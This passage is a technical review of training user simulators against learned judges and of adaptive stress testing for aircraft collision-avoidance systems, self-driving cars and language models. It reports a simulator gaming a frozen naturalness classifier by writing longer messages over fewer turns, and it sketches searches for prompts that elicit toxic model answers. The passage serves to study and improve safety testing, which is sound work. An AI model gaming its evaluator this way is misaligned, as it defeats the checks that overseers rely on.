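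Wang and colleagues' judge stays frozen, so its verdict is a fixed reward. Averaged over the real replies to a context, each possible reply has one expected score, and by the linearity result some single reply is optimal. The cap reduces the incentive to overshoot but doesn't remove it, because a rating of 5 still earns more than a tie. Suppose the judge rates the more common kind of reply one point above a tie and the less common kind one point below. Always responding with sympathy then earns 0.57 on average, and copying the human mixture earns 0.50. Lowering the cap to 4 would leave a smaller gap, 0.50 against 0.46. (These calculations follow from the reward formula and aren't in the paper.)

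How far a simulator moves towards that optimum depends on how long it trains and what constrains it. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for only about 100 updates on each dataset. They also used a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.001 is too small to prevent a collapse if training runs long enough.

A weaker evaluator fails much sooner. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator of people who use AI assistants for tasks with several requirements. Their evaluator was a 395-million-parameter classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated conversations. When they froze it, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Wang and colleagues' length penalty blocks the longer messages, and their simulator couldn't reduce the number of turns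 because it wrote only one reply at a time.

Gul and colleagues also found that language-model judges didn't reliably encourage realistic behaviour. They argue that a judge's instructions can't list everything that makes a conversation natural, such as its pace or how later messages follow from earlier ones. They trained their final simulator, UserLM-2.0, against a classifier that they updated every 25 steps. It met their standards for both following the task and sounding natural in 46.2% of test conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The standard for naturalness was lenient, since a conversation passed if any one of three classifiers gave it at least a 50% chance of being real.

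### Variety across replies

The studies by Gandhi et al. and Wang et al. provide little evidence about whether a simulator's replies vary as much as people's. In both, annotators saw only one reply from each model in each context, so an annotator who saw a sympathetic reply couldn't tell whether the model would sometimes ask a question instead.

The improvement in Gandhi and colleagues' average log-probability to −1.24 is indirect evidence that the model covers common human replies better, since a model that left out many of them would give them very low probabilities. But the average can improve even if the model still misses rare replies, and the improvement could also come from predicting what people usually say more accurately.

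Wang and colleagues' test procedure also reduces variety, because they sampled chat replies at a temperature of 0.6 and Reddit replies at 0.4. If a single token decided between sympathy and a question, a temperature of 0.4 would turn a 60/40 split into 73/27. However, their simulator receives each person's history, so its replies could differ realistically between people even if it always gave the same reply for any one person.

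*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) measures variety directly and separates two kinds of error. A simulator has low precision if it does things that real users rarely do, and low recall if it leaves out things that real users do. These are roughly the errors that reverse KL and forward KL penalise, respectively. The study tested 22 general language models and two trained simulators on coding and writing tasks, and found large differences between them and real users.

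Giving a model invented personas may not make its simulated users as varied as real ones. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) sorts real users' behaviour into clusters and counts how many contain at least one simulated user. Simulators given personas from an existing collection still produced users who behaved much alike. Sampling a combination of attributes for each simulated user brought their behaviour much closer to the real distribution.

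Descriptions drawn from real conversations also helped in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), where training a model to write better descriptions of users generally made the simulated conversations less alike and brought their overall mix of behaviour closer to that of the real ones. Simulated conversations may lack variety partly because models are trained as assistants. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), assistant-trained models tend to use the same assistant-like language whoever they are playing, while models without that training can stay varied if their prompts include examples of the style.

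## Test adversaries that must behave plausibly

Simulated people who behave like real ones seldom make a well-designed system fail. Developers can test a self-driving car's software in ordinary simulated traffic, such as SPACeR's. But if the car crashes once in a billion trips, they may need to simulate billions of trips to measure the crash rate.

Testers train an agent to look for failures. The agent controls the surroundings of the system under test, such as other drivers, pedestrians or a user's requests, and earns a reward when the system fails. With this reward alone, it tends to find failures that no real person would cause. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the other lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so engineers learn little from it.

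### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST), the method that Lee and colleagues describe, looks for the most probable way for the system to fail. At each step $t$ the agent chooses a disturbance $x_t$, which can be anything the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as a pilot's next command. A model of the surroundings gives this disturbance a probability $p(x_t|s_t)$. The agent's total reward is

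$$\sum_t \log p(x_t|s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

The sum is a likelihood reward. $R_E$ is a non-negative constant. $d$ is the miss distance, for example the closest distance between two aircraft.

The proof that this reward leads to the most likely failure is short. If $R_E+d$ is large enough, every path that ends in failure earns more than every path that doesn't. All failing paths get the same $R_E$, so they differ only in the sum of their log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the path's probability. The logarithm rises as its argument rises, so the failing path with the highest reward is also the most probable. (Lee and colleagues attribute this last step to the logarithm's convexity, but it only requires that the logarithm is increasing.)

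In the yellow-light example, suppose the agent controls an oncoming driver and the car under test crashes only if that driver accelerates. Accelerating earns a reward of −2.30, while braking earns −0.51 minus the penalty for finding no failure. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.79 for accelerating to be the best choice. With a penalty of 1, braking earns −1.51, so the agent brakes and finds no failure.

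An agent trained with a likelihood reward imitates people poorly because the reward favours the single most probable behaviour. This preference is intended in AST, where engineers want the agent to find the most likely failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue that finding this failure reveals a weakness engineers can fix and sets an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. They also warn that the search may get stuck on a less likely failure.

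### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They took the probabilities of the pilots' commands from a statistical model built from radar data. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

AST found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The researchers started the aircraft in positions likely to cause a conflict and then searched for the worst behaviour, so these percentages aren't collision rates. A search that finds no near-collision doesn't prove that the encounter is safe.

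In one case discovered, three aircraft had each received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X gave all three pilots the same climb rate to follow, so the aircraft approached one another without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

Other failures were less likely in reality than in the model. In some, a pilot flew the opposite way to the instruction before complying, or suddenly accelerated vertically towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues say pilots don't normally do this, and that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the model predicts. The simulator left out the earlier alert that real pilots get about nearby traffic.

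### Pedestrians at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The researchers specified the pedestrian model by hand rather than learning it from data. They assumed that people walk straight ahead on average, with small, normally distributed variations.

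Koren and colleagues tried three starting arrangements, and AST found collisions in all of them. In one, the pedestrian walked into the road and the car hit them because its software ignored anyone who hadn't yet left the kerb, which is a real fault with an obvious fix. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car, so Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian and say that these collisions don't help the car's designers.

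The experiment also replaced the log-probability with a substitute. It uses the Mahalanobis distance $M$, which measures how far an action is from the average in units of its usual spread, and gives a reward of $-\log(1+M)$. This no longer guarantees the most likely failure. For a bell curve, the log-density is $-M^2/2$ plus a constant. Compare a path containing one action at a distance of 6 with a path containing four actions at a distance of 1, where all other actions are exactly average. The substitute charges 1.95 for the first path and 2.77 for the second, so the agent prefers the first. But the first path's density is lower by a factor of $e^{16}$, about 9 million. A reward of $-M^2/2$ would rank the two correctly. (This calculation follows from the definitions and isn't in the paper.)

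Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, look for collisions in which the car is at fault. They use formal driving rules to decide at each step whether the car is responding properly to danger, and they count a collision as a failure only if the car has behaved improperly for long enough. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the original reward, but with the new reward it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the steps in most of them.

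They also found that AST kept rediscovering similar failures. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, it usually had the first car stop well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walk up to it. They added a reward bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found. But this bonus competes with plausibility. If the other reward terms were true log-probabilities, a bonus of 5 would make AST prefer a new failure to a familiar one even if the new one were up to 148 times less probable ($e^5$).

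### One failure or all of them

The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. Suppose one path to a crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each of 1,000 other paths has a probability of 1 in a million. AST returns the first path because it is the most likely. Together, the other paths have a probability of 1 in 1,000, ten times that of the first, so engineers who fixed only the failure that AST found would prevent about 9% of crashes. The limit that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer mention applies to the probability of each path, but not to the sum.

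Sampling from the *failure distribution* gives a fuller picture. This is the distribution of paths that the surroundings would produce if we kept only those ending in failure. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of a path $\tau$ and $\mu$ is the total probability of failure, each failing path has probability $p(\tau)/\mu$ in this distribution and every safe path has probability zero. In the example, 91% of samples would come from the 1,000 rarer paths.

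Adding entropy to AST's reward would make the failure distribution the optimum. By the entropy identity, if the entropy of the agent's distribution over paths has a weight of 1 and the penalty rules out safe paths, the best agent chooses each failing path in proportion to its probability. Leaving out the constant $R_E$, its total is $\log\mu$. Here that is −6.81, compared with −9.21 for an agent that always follows the most likely path. (This follows from the definitions and not from a published result.)

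Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use another route. They train a diffusion model to generate disturbances, simulate the results, and retrain it on the runs that came closest to failure. Repeating this moves the model towards the failure distribution. They compared their method, DiFS, with AST on several tasks. Two of these were landing a simulated spacecraft and testing a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground:

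| Task | Method | Runs ending in failure | True failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | AST | 91% | 3% |
| Spacecraft | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

A true failure counts as covered if the method generated a similar one. AST made the spacecraft fail more often than DiFS did, but almost always in the same way. The researchers found no distinct groups among the F-16 disturbances, yet AST still covered almost none of their variation, so its poor coverage isn't only due to missing whole categories of failure.

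The disturbances in both tasks were sensor errors, so these results don't measure how well either method reproduces the variety of human behaviour. Collecting 1,000 true spacecraft failures for the comparison took two billion random simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

### Estimating how often the system fails

An adversary causes failures far more often than ordinary people do, so testers can't use its failure rate directly. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If the adversary produces path $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, the estimate from $N$ runs is

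$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\text{ ends in failure}]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight is again a density ratio, with ordinary behaviour on top and the adversary's underneath.

Suppose a crash happens only if three oncoming drivers all accelerate at a yellow light. If each does so 10% of the time, independently, the crash probability is 0.001, and a thousand ordinary simulations contain one crash on average. An adversary that makes each driver accelerate half the time causes an average of 125 crashes in a thousand runs. Each crash is weighted by $(0.1/0.5)^3=0.008$, the ratio of its probability under ordinary driving to its probability under the adversary, so the estimated crash rate is still $125\times0.008/1000=0.001$. The typical error in the estimate falls from about 100% of the true rate to about 8%.

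The estimate is correct on average only if the adversary can produce every failure that ordinary behaviour can. In the earlier example, an adversary that always follows the most likely path would estimate the failure rate as 1 in 10,000 every time. The true rate is 11 times as high, but the results would not show the error.

For this reason, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains its adversary by minimising forward KL from the failure distribution, which strongly penalises the adversary for leaving failures out. One test used a version of the crosswalk where the car hit the pedestrian in about 6 of every 100,000 ordinary runs. With 50,000 simulations, the method's estimates of this rate were off by 9% on average, compared with 28% for ordinary simulation. On another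 task, a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right, a simpler method learned to push it only one way, and its estimate was 54% too low.

The rarity of failures also limits the training of such adversaries. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance-sampling methods need many examples of failure to learn from. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error guarantees for a limited number of samples.

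Such guarantees can't correct a wrong model of people. If the reference model in the yellow-light example gives drivers a 5% chance of accelerating instead of 10%, each crash gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated crash rate is one eighth of the correct value. The probabilities of rare human actions matter most here, and recordings measure them least accurately.

### Learned models of traffic

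Hand-set models like the one in the crosswalk test can't capture how road users respond to one another. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) replaces them with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Its method, STRIVE, starts from a real scene and represents each car's future movement as a short list of numbers, which the network turns into a path. STRIVE then adjusts these numbers to make one of the cars hit the car driven by the software under test. Penalties keep the numbers probable under the network, keep the scene close to the original, and stop the other cars from hitting one another.

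The recordings contained no collisions, so a strong plausibility penalty made it hard for any car to cause one. STRIVE therefore reduces the penalty almost to zero for the car closest to colliding. That car still has to move as a real vehicle can, but the penalty constrains its driver the least, even though that driver's plausibility matters most. The researchers then run a second search to check whether the software could have avoided the crash, and discard scenes where it couldn't.

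Later methods still have to balance the two aims. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) explains that optimising only for failures can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the adversary ineffective. In tests of *Adv-BMT* (2025), the adversary hit the car under test more often than those of earlier methods, but its speeds and accelerations were slightly less realistic, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

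Even a perfect adversary would drive somewhat differently from ordinary drivers. If people accelerate at 10% of yellow lights but crash only when they accelerate, then the driver accelerated in 100% of the crashes. A correct sample of human-caused crashes would therefore look unrealistic compared with all driving. Real crashes are a better comparison, but recordings of them are scarce. *RCG* (2025) moves in this direction by basing its adversaries on the structure of real crashes, and it criticises earlier methods for focusing too much on getting close to a collision.

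Two methods from 2026 start by choosing a collision. *CCFM* (2026) picks a type of collision that is physically possible and adjusts paths from a learned traffic model until they produce it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, use a learned model to choose a plausible time and place for a crash, put a new vehicle there in contact with the car under test, and generate its path backwards in time. Driving agents trained on the resulting scenes had a 31% lower collision rate in dangerous scenes from Waymo's data, but this figure doesn't measure how likely real drivers are to cause such crashes.

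### Test prompts for language models

Testers of language models look for prompts that lead to a bad answer, such as a toxic one. A search that scores only the answer may produce prompts that no user would type. As in AST, testers can discourage this by adding the prompt's log-probability under a reference model of ordinary text to the answer's score.

The weight on the likelihood term affects how varied the prompts are. If several kinds of request expose equally serious faults, likelihood alone leads the search to the most common kind. Adding entropy restores the other kinds, as it does for actions at the yellow light. Lowering the likelihood weight then makes rare faults easier to find but also allows more unnatural wording.

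Language models assign high likelihood to repetitive text, so high likelihood doesn't guarantee natural wording. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) uses likelihood to check the fluency of finished test prompts, treating low perplexity as a good sign if it is also close to that of human text. The researchers measured perplexity with a simple model trained on novels, because large language models also learn from slang, code and other languages, which can distort the score. Because the simple model predicts each word from the four before it, it can detect a garbled phrase but not a prompt whose ending is unrelated to its beginning. It was therefore sensible that the researchers also asked people to compare the fluency of prompts.

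### What counts as plausible

In a long test, the whole sequence of actions must be plausible, because a sequence can be very unlikely even when each action is reasonably likely. If a driver has a 10% chance of accelerating at each yellow light and the decisions are independent, the probability of accelerating at ten in a row is one in ten billion. AST adds up the log-probabilities of the actions, so it penalises such a sequence heavily.

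Scoring the whole sequence requires a model that accounts for how one action relates to the next. If one driver in ten always accelerates, a reference model with no information about who is driving would underestimate the sequence's probability by a factor of a billion, and the adversary would avoid a realistic test.

An adversary can also be too predictable. In the crosswalk test where the car was at fault, the agent's total reward was −1.7. Drawing the pedestrian's motion and the sensor errors at random from the same model would give a reward of about −1.2 per step (a figure derived from the model, not reported in the paper). In the most likely failure, therefore, the pedestrian walked more steadily and the sensors were more accurate than the model would normally produce. Sampling from the distribution of failures, instead of finding the most likely one, would include ordinary variation.

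Human judges can catch errors that the model can't, as when Lee and colleagues recognised that real pilots would have had an earlier warning. But someone watching a simulated crash can judge only whether a person might drive that way, not whether it happens at one traffic light in a thousand or one in a million. That is enough for finding and fixing a fault. To estimate a crash rate, engineers need to have checked the human model's probabilities against recordings, including its probabilities for the rare actions that cause crashes.
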